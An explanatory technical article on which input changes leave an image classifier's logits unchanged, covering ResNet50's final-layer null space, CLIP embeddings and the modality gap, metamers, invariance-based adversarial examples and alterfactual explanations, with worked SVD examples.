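# Null-space analysis of image classifiers and the description of equivalent inputs in natural language

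## How an image classifier reaches its scores, and how CLIP links images to words

An image classifier takes a photograph and computes a score for every category on a fixed list, such as "jellyfish" or "sports car". Two different photographs can get exactly the same scores. In most classifiers, the last step is multiplication by a matrix, and that matrix alone determines which changes to the input of that step leave the scores unchanged. Describing in words how the two photographs differ requires a second model that compares pictures with phrases.

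*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its opening illustration shows pairs of pictures that represent internal features of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. The features in each pair produce the same scores, but while some pairs look nearly alike, others differ greatly in meaning. Yadid and colleagues consider it generally good for scores to stay the same when the background or lighting changes, since a classifier should recognise a dog on any lawn. It may be a fault if scores stay the same when the meaning changes.

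### From pixels to a label

He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed ResNet50 and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labeled with one of 1,000 classes (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). The 2012 edition of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

Suppose the photograph shows a jellyfish. The network takes in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Most of its layers are convolutions. Each convolution computes weighted sums over small patches of the grid, using the same weights at every position. A first convolution and a pooling step shrink the grid to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks of three convolutions follow, and each block adds its result to its own input. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this shortcut because networks without it got worse beyond a certain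 depth. Their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one, even on the training images. Over the sixteen blocks, the grid shrinks to 7 by 7, while the count of numbers at each position grows to 2,048.

ResNet50 then averages each of these 2,048 channels over the 49 positions to produce the feature vector, f. Shuffling the positions would not change f, so some information about layout is lost before scoring starts. Training set the weights that produce the entries of f, and nobody specified what each entry should represent.

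The last linear layer, called the head, is a matrix W with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Row k, written w_k, holds the weights for class k, and the score for that class is a weighted sum plus a fixed bias:

z_k = w_k · f + b_k

These 1,000 raw scores are the logits. The head has more than two million weights, but it only multiplies and adds, so it is far easier to analyse than the layers below it. Since it takes in 2,048 numbers and outputs 1,000, some changes to f must leave every logit unchanged. Those changes make up the null space of W.

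A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000))

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent, and the classifier outputs the label of the first class. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Requiring two inputs to have equal logits is therefore stricter than requiring equal probabilities, which is much stricter than requiring the same label. Yadid and colleagues use the strictest of these conditions and hold the logits fixed.

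### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has no fixed list of classes. Researchers at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). To cover many subjects, they searched with 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

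The model has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the version called ViT-B/32. Because both vectors lie in one space, it makes sense to ask how far apart they point. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, and 0 when they are at a right angle. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths, so either can be calculated from the other. Yadid and colleagues give their results as angles.

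Training runs on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each image the loss treats all the captions in the batch as if they were classes, and it is low when the softmax puts a high probability on the right one:

loss for image i = −log [ exp(cos(x_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(x_i, y_j)/τ) ]

Here x_i is the image's vector and y_j runs over the caption vectors. A matching term does the same for each caption over all the images. Minimising both terms raises the cosines of 32,768 true pairs and lowers those of more than a billion false ones. The temperature τ is also learned. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value as 1/100. At that value, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets about 150 times the probability of one with 0.25, though the two angles differ by only three degrees.

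Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly. Picking the right caption out of a batch is an easier task. However, it rewards only what distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch, so the network gets little training on details that seldom decide the choice.

Once trained, CLIP can classify images using any list of class names. Radford and colleagues put each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encoded the sentences, and chose the class whose sentence had the highest cosine similarity to the image. Their best model reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. They point out that this procedure is again a linear classifier. The text vectors replace the rows of W, so anyone can add a row by writing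 a phrase, which makes CLIP attractive for naming things inside another network.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the phrase is worded. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Using the template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different templates raised it by another 3.5. CLIP also did poorly at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car, so it is poorly suited to naming differences in number or distance between two images.

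There is some evidence that phrases matched to directions in CLIP's space describe what those directions represent. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) matched phrases to the outputs of separate components of the image encoder. For one component, the top phrases described a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. They then removed the components associated with a misleading cue in Waterbirds, a dataset where the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. Accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 48 to 73 percent. So matched phrases can identify something the model uses, at least in CLIP, but features from another network need to be tested separately.

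### The modality gap, and what an angle is worth

Liang and colleagues found that CLIP puts image vectors and text vectors in two completely separate regions, so a photograph and its caption do not land close together. They named this separation the modality gap. On 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the centres of the two groups lay 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) shows that two of the 512 coordinates are enough to tell images from captions on MS-COCO without error.

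Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues observed that even an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. When they randomly initialised one network 25 times and fed it the same data, each copy produced a different cone. The image and text encoders therefore start with separate cones, and Liang and colleagues argue that the training loss keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that excluded the causes proposed in earlier work. A gap was still present after training, which suggests that the contrastive loss itself causes it.

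Levi and Gilboa argue that having the vectors off-centre helps CLIP in training. An image of a common subject has many captions that fit it almost as well as the true one, but training counts them all as wrong, and an off-centre cloud of vectors reduces the resulting penalty. When Levi and Gilboa moved the image vectors towards or away from the origin, the loss was lowest near the vectors' original position.

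Whatever its cause, the gap changes how to interpret an angle. Published measurements indicate the scale. Liang and colleagues averaged the cosine over pairs of images and over pairs of captions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports the average between images and captions in general, most of which do not match. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) gives the usual value for a generated picture and its own prompt, and *FINEMATCH* (2024) gives the average for captions that get some detail of their image wrong.

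| Comparison | Cosine | Angle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, average | 0.47 | 62° | Liang and colleagues |
| Two captions, average | 0.51 | 59° | Liang and colleagues |
| Picture and its own prompt | about 0.3 | about 72.5° | *Faster Diffusion* |
| Image and caption with a wrong detail, average | 0.30 to 0.35 | 72.5° to 69.5° | *FINEMATCH* |
| Images and captions at large, average | about 0 | about 90° | *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* |

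An angle of 72 degrees between a photograph and a phrase thus indicates a good match. By Liang and colleagues' figures, two photographs at the same angle would have less in common than an average pair. The numbers vary somewhat between CLIP versions. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses the cosine to score automatic captions, multiplies it by 2.5 to spread the scores between 0 and 1, and warns that this factor suits only ViT-B/32.

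Captions that contain a wrong detail score as high as correct captions usually do, so a small angle between image and text doesn't show that every word of a phrase is right. Ranking captions against each other is more reliable. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, gave each MS-COCO photograph the caption of a similar photograph and tested 22 image-text models, including CLIP. Two annotators both judged an estimated 61 percent of the new captions wrong. For the swaps that both rejected, the original caption ranked first in 56 percent of searches and the substitute in 2.5 percent (medians over the models). The substitute still made the top ten in about 30 percent. A broader measure, the overlap between an image's fifty nearest images and its caption's fifty nearest captions, fell only from 0.256 to 0.197, so image and text can agree very well about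 the kind of scene even when a detail is wrong.

A common way to close the gap between image and text vectors is to subtract the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* before they compare a classifier's features with concepts. However, *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes a correction that steadily shrank the gap on ten classification datasets, while accuracy eventually fell. A more modest option is to leave the gap in place and compare two image vectors with the same phrase. Both image vectors have roughly the same offset from the text vectors, so most of it should cancel in the difference between their angles to the phrase.

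Describing a change that does not affect a classifier's scores takes four steps. The first is to find two feature vectors with the same logits, which can be calculated exactly from the null space of W. Next, a translator, a map fitted for this purpose, carries both vectors into the image region of CLIP's space. The third step measures the angle between the translated vectors in degrees, finds which phrases are closer to one vector than to the other, and uses these measurements to name the difference. The last step is to check the name, because a phrase can fit the translated vectors well and still not describe anything the classifier computes.

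## What it means for a classifier to treat two images as the same

A classifier can treat two photographs as the same in a loose sense or a strict one. ResNet50 may label both "jellyfish" with quite different probabilities, which is the loose sense, or give both exactly the same 1,000 logits, which is the strict sense. Whether this is a fault depends on which sense applies and on how a person would interpret the two pictures.

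### Four grades of sameness

From strictest to loosest, two images x and x′ may share their activations at some layer (the numbers that layer computes), their logits, their probabilities, or only their label. The table uses the feature vector f as an example of activations. The last column gives the number of independent directions in which a small change to the 150,528 pixel values of x preserves the match.

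| What has to match | Condition | Directions left free |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | f(x′) = f(x) | at least 148,480 |
| Logits | z(x′) = z(x) | at least 149,528 |
| Probabilities | p(x′) = p(x) | at least 149,529 |
| Label | same class scores highest | 150,528 |

These figures come from counting equations. ResNet50 consists of weighted sums, pooling, and a step that replaces negative values with zero, so it acts like one large matrix on small enough changes to almost any image. Even keeping the whole feature vector f fixed imposes only 2,048 linear equations on those changes. Each equation removes at most one direction, so more than 98 percent of the directions remain free.

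Each set of images contains the one before it:

{same activations} ⊆ {same logits} ⊆ {same probabilities} ⊆ {same label}

The network computes each of these quantities from the one before, so two images that agree at one stage agree at every later stage. They can still differ at any earlier stage. Two different feature vectors have equal logits if their difference lies in the null space of W. Different logits can give the same probabilities, and different probabilities can give the same label, as with logits of 5, 3 and 1 and logits of 5, 4 and 1.

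The step from logits to probabilities loses exactly one number. If we add a constant c to every logit, the softmax cancels it:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = e^c exp(z_k) / (e^c Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_k

Conversely, if two images have equal probabilities, their logits can differ only by a constant added to every class, because log p_k equals z_k minus a quantity that is the same for all classes.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a classifier's softmax output unchanged, but the constant can still carry some visual information. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator trained to reconstruct small images from a classifier's logits. Adding a constant to all the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-152, which had been trained on images perturbed to fool it, mainly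 changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. When real photographs were brightened, the constant that best fit the change in their logits grew with the brightness. The training objective does not require this relationship, and the effect was much weaker in a network with standard training.

### Semantic and nuisance changes

These definitions don't distinguish images that a classifier should treat as the same from images that it shouldn't. That requires a standard outside the classifier. The literature calls this standard an oracle, a function O that gives the true label of any image. In practice the oracle is a person, or several people who agree. A change Δ is semantic if it alters the oracle's label, so that O(x + Δ) ≠ O(x), and a nuisance change if it doesn't. For example, moving the jellyfish to the left of the frame is a nuisance change, while turning it into an umbrella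 is a semantic change. The division depends on the task, because the sea behind the jellyfish is a nuisance when naming animals but determines the label when naming places.

The familiar kind of adversarial example is a nuisance change that alters the classifier's output. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph can change its predicted label even though people notice no difference. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the change alters the oracle's label but not the classifier's output.

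Versions of this second definition differ in what must match. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) allows a change of any size but requires the activations at some layer to match. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) requires only the same label. It points out that the task would then be trivial if the change could be any size, because any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would qualify as a match for a picture of an 8. The paper therefore limits the size of the change. It also requires the new image to have a recognisable label of its own, which rules out noise that the classifier calls an 8.

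### One image with another image's logits

Jacobsen and colleagues started the argument that classifiers ignore too much. An ordinary network discards information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out which other images would produce the same logits. They built a network that discards nothing, because every layer has an exact inverse. It outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and it can be run backwards from its output to an image. Only 1,000 of the outputs serve as logits. They call these the semantic variables, z_s, and the rest, which the softmax never receives, the nuisance variables, z_n. On ImageNet the network's top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, was 29.5 percent, against 24.7 percent for ResNet50. The gap is too small to attribute the network's behaviour to bad training.

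In colour science, metamers are lights with different spectra that look identical to people. Jacobsen and colleagues made metamers for their network by recombining its outputs. They ran two images A and B forwards, kept z_s from A and z_n from B, and ran the combination backwards:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

By construction, the new image has exactly the same logits as A, but it looks like B. The same thing happened with almost any pair of ImageNet photographs, and with handwritten digits from MNIST. If the logits had captured what makes A a jellyfish, and the nuisance variables had held only pose and background, the new image would have shown a jellyfish in B's surroundings.

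Those judgements rest on people looking at pictures, but a synthetic test used an exact rule instead. The data were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and a point's class was the sphere it lay on. Paths of metamers ran from one sphere to the other while the logits stayed fixed. Along those paths, the classifier did not respond to the radius, the only property that separates the classes.

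Invertible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet50 that has no inverse. They started from an image B and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its logits matched those of another image, A, while it still looked like B. This extends the finding to ordinary networks. The result is an invariance-based example when compared with A, because the two have the same logits but different content. But it is also a standard adversarial example, because the perturbation changed B's logits without changing its content. On an ordinary network, the test may therefore partly measure the sensitivity that researchers already knew about.

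They put the blame on the training loss. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and it falls as soon as the logits predict the class from any cue that works on the training images. It gives the network no reason to use the remaining cues, and no reason to keep class information out of z_n. Their replacement, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent that tries to read the class from z_n alone and gives it probability q_y. The network minimises, and the opponent maximises,

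−log p_y(z_s) + log q_y(z_n)

together with a further term that pushes z_s and z_n towards statistical independence. On MNIST, swapping the nuisance variables then mostly changed the style of a digit and left its identity alone. The new loss also lowered errors on shiftMNIST, a variant in which the training digits carry a giveaway, such as a single pixel whose position encodes the class, and the test digits do not. The separation stayed incomplete, though. A classifier that read only z_n was still wrong just 27.7 percent of the time, where guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

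### When ignoring something is a fault

A classifier is supposed to ignore backgrounds and lighting, and any function from 150,528 numbers to 1,000 has to map some different inputs to the same output. The equation counts above would also hold for a perfect classifier of this design. Evidence of a fault therefore has to come from what the equivalent images show, not from the fact that many exist.

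Here metameric sampling has a weakness. It draws z_s from one photograph and z_n from another, independently. The resulting images follow the distribution of real photographs only if the two sets of variables are independent in real photographs:

p(z_s, z_n) = p(z_s) p(z_n)

The logits and the nuisance variables z_n both predict the class, so jellyfish logits normally come with jellyfish nuisance variables, and the sampling breaks up this pairing. The more class information z_n holds, the more striking the metamers look and the less likely they are to occur naturally. Metamers show how the network computes its scores on such images, and an attacker could exploit them, but they are not evidence that two camera photographs would ever have the same logits despite looking so different.

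Teterwak and colleagues' generator gives some idea of what happens closer to natural images, because they trained it to produce pictures that look real and fit the logits it received. From the 1,000 logits it recovered colours, textures, backgrounds and the objects themselves, but it lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of hockey players. When they kept the logits and varied only the generator's random input, the pictures changed mostly in pose, size and position, which are all nuisance changes. This is compatible with the 2018 result, though it looks like the opposite, because logits can narrow down a natural photograph quite tightly while leaving pixel arrays in general almost unconstrained.

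Teterwak and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into the classifier. For images originally classified correctly, the standard network gave the reconstruction the same class only 49.3 percent of the time, and the adversarially trained network did so 54 percent of the time. A reconstruction that gets a different class is not equivalent to the original in any of the four senses. The generator is therefore weaker evidence about which images share the same logits than about what information the logits contain.

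For pixel arrays in general, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much room a label takes up. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network gave a chosen class more than 90 percent probability, and repeated this many times. From the variances λ_j of the resulting images along their principal directions they computed an effective dimension, the participation ratio:

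d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The effective dimension of a set of images equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the full pixel count if the variation is equal in every direction. For images that a standard ResNet-50 treats as the same, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single ImageNet class. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a cosine similarity of 0.6 between image and phrase, twice what a natural photograph usually reaches. The images that met this requirement looked like noise, and their effective dimension still exceeded 135,000, whether the phrase described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

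The ratio partly reflects the starting points, since every sample began as uniform noise, which already varies equally in all directions. That is still informative, because it means the optimisation hardly had to move the samples. On CIFAR10, a set of tiny images with 3,072 pixel values each, the ratio was about 3,060 for the standard network and about 250 for the most robust adversarially trained networks, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs. A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

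Studies that use the strictest grade, matching activations, reach similar results. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People classified metamers from early layers tolerably well, but their accuracy fell to near chance for those from deep layers. Adversarial training helped most but did not close the gap. Unlike in the 2018 failure, people saw noise rather than an object of another class, and noise does not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based adversarial example.

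How an equivalent image looks also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers found by gradient descent with invariant images found without gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks classified the gradient-free images far more accurately than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images were further from the original photograph. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), late-layer metamers were unrecognisable when they matched a single network but could look natural when they matched several at once. This suggests that much of the noise comes from quirks of individual networks. So although an unrecognisable metamer proves that the network treats one strange image as equivalent to the original, it is poor evidence of what equivalent images typically look like.

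Tramèr and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of harm. They took MNIST digits and searched for the smallest change that would turn each one into another digit. Their program found the closest training image of a different class, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and copied over parts of the difference. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the judges agreed on a new label. Changing about 26 pixels per image succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded for 37 percent of digits and the manual edits for 88 percent.

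They then tested classifiers on the successful images. When few pixels had been changed, an undefended network matched the human judges' labels on 80 percent of the images. Networks built to resist small perturbations matched them on 27 to 58 percent, although all of them scored 99 percent on clean digits. One defence came with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the label. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it matched the judges' labels 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even where the digit had become another digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that training classifiers to resist small perturbations makes them more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

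Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a different digit. Training for robustness to changes larger than ε* forces the classifier to ignore at least one semantic change. Training for robustness only to smaller changes can leave it sensitive to larger changes that people would consider meaningless. Pixel distance and human judgement rank changes differently, so no single threshold separates the changes that matter to people from those that don't. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree more with the human judges, but networks trained with large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

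Adversarial training thus appears to increase excessive invariance here and reduce it in the studies of metamers and reconstructions, but the two findings concern different grades. Tramèr and colleagues note, citing Engstrom and colleagues (2019), that it is hard to find images of different classes with nearly equal logits for adversarially trained networks. They also note that their own result concerns the label under small changes and implies nothing about feature layers. A claim that a training method cures excessive invariance therefore needs to specify the grade.

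### Explaining a decision by what it ignores

Equivalent inputs can also help explain a classifier's decision. The usual approach is a counterfactual explanation, which shows the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, someone refused a loan might be told, "if your income were higher, you would get the credit". Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) observe in *Alterfactual Explanations* that this does not show whether skin colour also mattered. They propose adding a complementary statement, such as "whatever your skin colour, the decision would be the same". A third type, the semifactual explanation, moves an input towards the decision boundary and stops just short of it.

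An alterfactual explanation of an input x is an input a that lies as far from x as possible, with the same decision and the same distance to the decision boundary B:

maximise d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

The change has to be large because a small one would not convince anybody that the feature is irrelevant. Requiring the distance to the decision boundary to stay the same is stricter than requiring only the same label. For two classes and a linear head, the distance from a feature vector f to the boundary is |w · f + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the difference between the two weight rows and b is the difference between the biases. If both the label and this distance stay the same, so does the gap between the two logits, and therefore the probabilities.

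Mertes and colleagues first tested the idea with an imaginary AI that detected forged documents. A document counted as forged if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The document's year had no effect. They randomly assigned 113 people recruited online to see alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both, or no explanation. Participants predicted eight of the AI's decisions and then rated how relevant each feature was. Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The alterfactual group understood the features better than the counterfactual group (p = .011, effect size d = 0.89), the group shown both (d = 1.24) and the group with no explanation (d = 0.82).

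This is less convincing than it looks, because nearly all of the advantage came from parchment colour, which matters only for some documents. The groups did not differ significantly on the year, the only feature that was always irrelevant and therefore the one where an explanation by irrelevance should help most. The groups were also no longer random, because Mertes and colleagues moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. The degrees of freedom in their satisfaction test imply that only 45 of the 113 people remained in the three explanation groups.

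In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a real classifier that told ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7 percent accuracy. A generator produced the explanations. Its alterfactuals kept the predicted class in 96.2 percent of cases but changed the images heavily, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.32, where 1 means identical. Its counterfactuals changed the class in 87.7 percent of cases, with an average similarity of 0.90. This time 131 people aged 18 to 29, in four groups, predicted the classifier's decisions for eight shoes, four of which it had misclassified.

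The results were the reverse. Participants who saw alterfactuals predicted better than those without explanations (d = 0.79) and somewhat better than those with counterfactuals (d = 0.51, p = .042). Participants who saw both kinds also predicted better than those who saw only counterfactuals (d = 0.69). The groups did not differ in how well they understood which features mattered. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, and the group without explanations did identify the relevant features well. Another possible reason is that the pictures revealed the classifier's choice, since the generator was trained to make alterfactuals look like real members of the chosen class.

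The two studies make it plausible that people can learn something from sameness that they do not learn from counterfactuals, but their findings differ on what that is. Neither study tests how far one example generalises. An alterfactual that changes both the colour and the shaft of a boot shows that the combined change made no difference. One change could still have cancelled the other, and Mertes and colleagues concede that an unchanged distance to the boundary does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed. The null space of a linear head does not have this problem at the level of feature vectors. If adding a direction to one feature vector leaves the output of W unchanged, then adding any multiple of that direction to any feature vector does too, alone or combined with other such directions.

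## The null space of the last layer

Finding two images with the same logits takes a search, but finding two feature vectors with the same logits takes only the weights of the head. If v lies in the null space of W, then Wv = 0, and adding v to a feature vector f has no effect on the scores:

W(f + v) = Wf + Wv = Wf

Adding a null-space vector v to a feature vector leaves all the logits exactly the same, because Wv = 0 and the bias is constant. We can use a standard factorisation of W to find these vectors and to calculate how much of a given feature vector lies in the null space.

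### Splitting a feature vector in two

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a product of three others:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

For a head with c classes and feature vectors of m numbers, the columns v_1, …, v_m of V are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the whole feature space. Σ has the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and U holds the corresponding directions in logit space. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) defines v_1 as the unit vector v that makes Wv longest, v_2 as the one that makes it longest among those at right angles to v_1, and so on. Each σ_i is the length of Wv_i, so a step of length 1 along v_i moves the logits a distance σ_i.

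The rank r of W is the number of singular values above zero. Yadid and colleagues collect the first r columns of V in a matrix V_p and the remaining columns in V_n. W turns every column of V_n into zero, so these columns span the null space, while those of V_p span the row space. Each set gives a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in one space and drops the rest:

Π_p = V_p V_pᵀ
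Π_n = V_n V_nᵀ

The null component of f is Π_n f. To compute it, we multiply f by V_nᵀ, which gives the coordinate of f along each null direction, and then multiply by V_n, which combines those coordinates into a vector. The two projectors add up to the identity matrix, so f = Π_p f + Π_n f. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of f. We can therefore calculate what share of a feature vector's squared length lies in the null space.

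Null removal subtracts the null component:

f̃ = f − Π_n f = Π_p f

The new vector f̃ has the same logits as f. It is the shortest vector with those logits, since every other one is f̃ plus a nonzero vector from the null space. Any two feature vectors with equal logits give the same f̃, so null removal takes away exactly the differences that don't affect the logits.

### A head with three inputs and two classes

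If a head's matrix W has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a vector (a, b, c) lies in its null space when a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, which leaves only multiples of (1, 1, −1). Dividing (1, 1, −1) by its length gives the unit vector n = (1, 1, −1)/√3.

Suppose an image has the feature vector f = (3, 0, 1). Its logits, without the bias, are 3 + 1 = 4 and 0 + 1 = 1. The length of f along n is (3 + 0 − 1)/√3 = 2/√3, so the null component is 2/√3 times n, or about (0.67, 0.67, −0.67). It accounts for 13 percent of the squared length of f. Subtracting it gives (2.33, −0.67, 1.67), whose logits are again 4 and 1.

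| Feature vector | How it arises | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | original | 4, 1 | 95.3%, 4.7% |
| (2.33, −0.67, 1.67) | null removal | 4, 1 | 95.3%, 4.7% |
| (13, 10, −9) | adding 10 × (1, 1, −1) | 4, 1 | 95.3%, 4.7% |
| (3, 0, 2) | adding (0, 0, 1) | 5, 2 | 95.3%, 4.7% |

The second and third vectors contain negative numbers. ResNet50 cannot produce such vectors, because it replaces negative values with zero before averaging to get the feature vector. Null removal can therefore give a feature vector that no image has, which is one reason equivalent features do not guarantee equivalent images.

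The last row of the table shows a direction that changes the logits but not the probabilities. Adding (0, 0, 1) raises both logits by 1, and the softmax cancels the increase. This direction is not in the null space, so null removal does not take it out. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives a general formula for it, p = W†1, where 1 is a list of ones and W† is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. In the example, p is (0.33, 0.33, 0.67), which differs from (0, 0, 1) only by a null vector.

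This small head responds more strongly to p than to any other direction, because p corresponds to the larger of its two singular values, √3 and 1. Trained classifiers appear to respond to p only weakly. In many of the networks that Zöngür and colleagues examined, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, p lined up almost perfectly with the direction of the smallest nonzero singular value. They suggest that this alignment develops during training because moving along p never changes the loss.

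### How many directions the head ignores

The null space has m − r dimensions. The rank r cannot exceed the number of classes c, so the null space has at least m − c dimensions. With 1,000 classes, ResNet50's 2,048 features leave at least 1,048 null dimensions. DinoViT, a vision transformer that Yadid and colleagues compare with it, has 1,024 features, so its null space has at least 24 dimensions. A network with 768 features usually has no null space, because 1,000 rows are enough to span all 768 dimensions. Different feature vectors then always get different logits, though different images may still share a feature vector.

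A vector pointing in a random direction has on average 51 percent of its squared length in ResNet50's null space, but only 2.3 percent in a null space of 24 dimensions out of 1,024. Real feature vectors are not random, but a gap this large affects any comparison between the two models.

Computers round numbers, so a singular value that should be zero comes out as a very small number, and finding the rank requires a judgement about which values to count as zero. Yadid and colleagues therefore describe their null space as approximate and check it directly. They moved feature vectors by the same distance in a null direction, a random direction and a direction to which the logits are sensitive. The null steps changed the logits negligibly, while the other two changed them noticeably.

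One can also raise the cut-off so that directions with small singular values count as ignored. Zöngür and colleagues do this, calling the part of a feature vector along the first k columns of V "decisive" and the rest "insignificant". They choose k so that the two parts of the training images' feature vectors are, on average, as close to equal in length as possible, which avoids tuning k separately for each model. With the higher cut-off, dropping the insignificant part keeps the logits only approximately the same. If σ is the largest singular value among the dropped directions, dropping a part of length s can move the logits by up to σs.

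A small change in the logits can still matter when two classes are alike. Suppose that two breeds of dog have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.01, 1). The head can distinguish them only by the second entry of the feature vector. The smaller singular value is about 0.007, and its direction is very close to (0, 1, 0). A cut-off of 0.01 would count this direction as part of the null space, and removing it would give every image practically the same score for both breeds. A strict cut-off is therefore safer for claims about which changes leave the classifier's output unchanged, while a looser one can be reasonable for detecting unusual inputs.

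### Weights rather than data

Another common way to split a feature space is principal component analysis (PCA), which decomposes the covariance of many images' feature vectors to find the directions in which they vary most. The SVD of W uses no data, so the two methods can rank directions differently. In the three-number example, the feature vectors of a set of images could vary mostly along (1, 1, −1). PCA would then rank this direction first, even though moving along it doesn't change the head's output.

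Zöngür and colleagues tested whether training aligns the two sets of directions. Using ResNet-50 and ImageNet training images, they compared p, the direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged, with the directions from each method. The direction p matched the weakest nonzero direction of W, but it also overlapped with many of the directions in which the features varied most, and it overlapped most with the first of these. Features can therefore vary a great deal in a direction that does not affect the predicted probabilities. Dropping the low-variance directions may also change the logits.

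The null space of W does not depend on the choice of photographs, but it covers only the equivalences between inputs that arise in the last layer. If all the equations behind the count are independent, 149,528 pixel directions leave ResNet50's logits unchanged, and the last layer accounts for only 1,048 of them. Earlier layers account for the other 99.3 percent, which this method cannot detect. For example, W cannot reveal the layout information that ResNet50 loses by averaging over the grid. These counts do not measure importance, since one direction could carry more meaning than thousands that only add faint noise.

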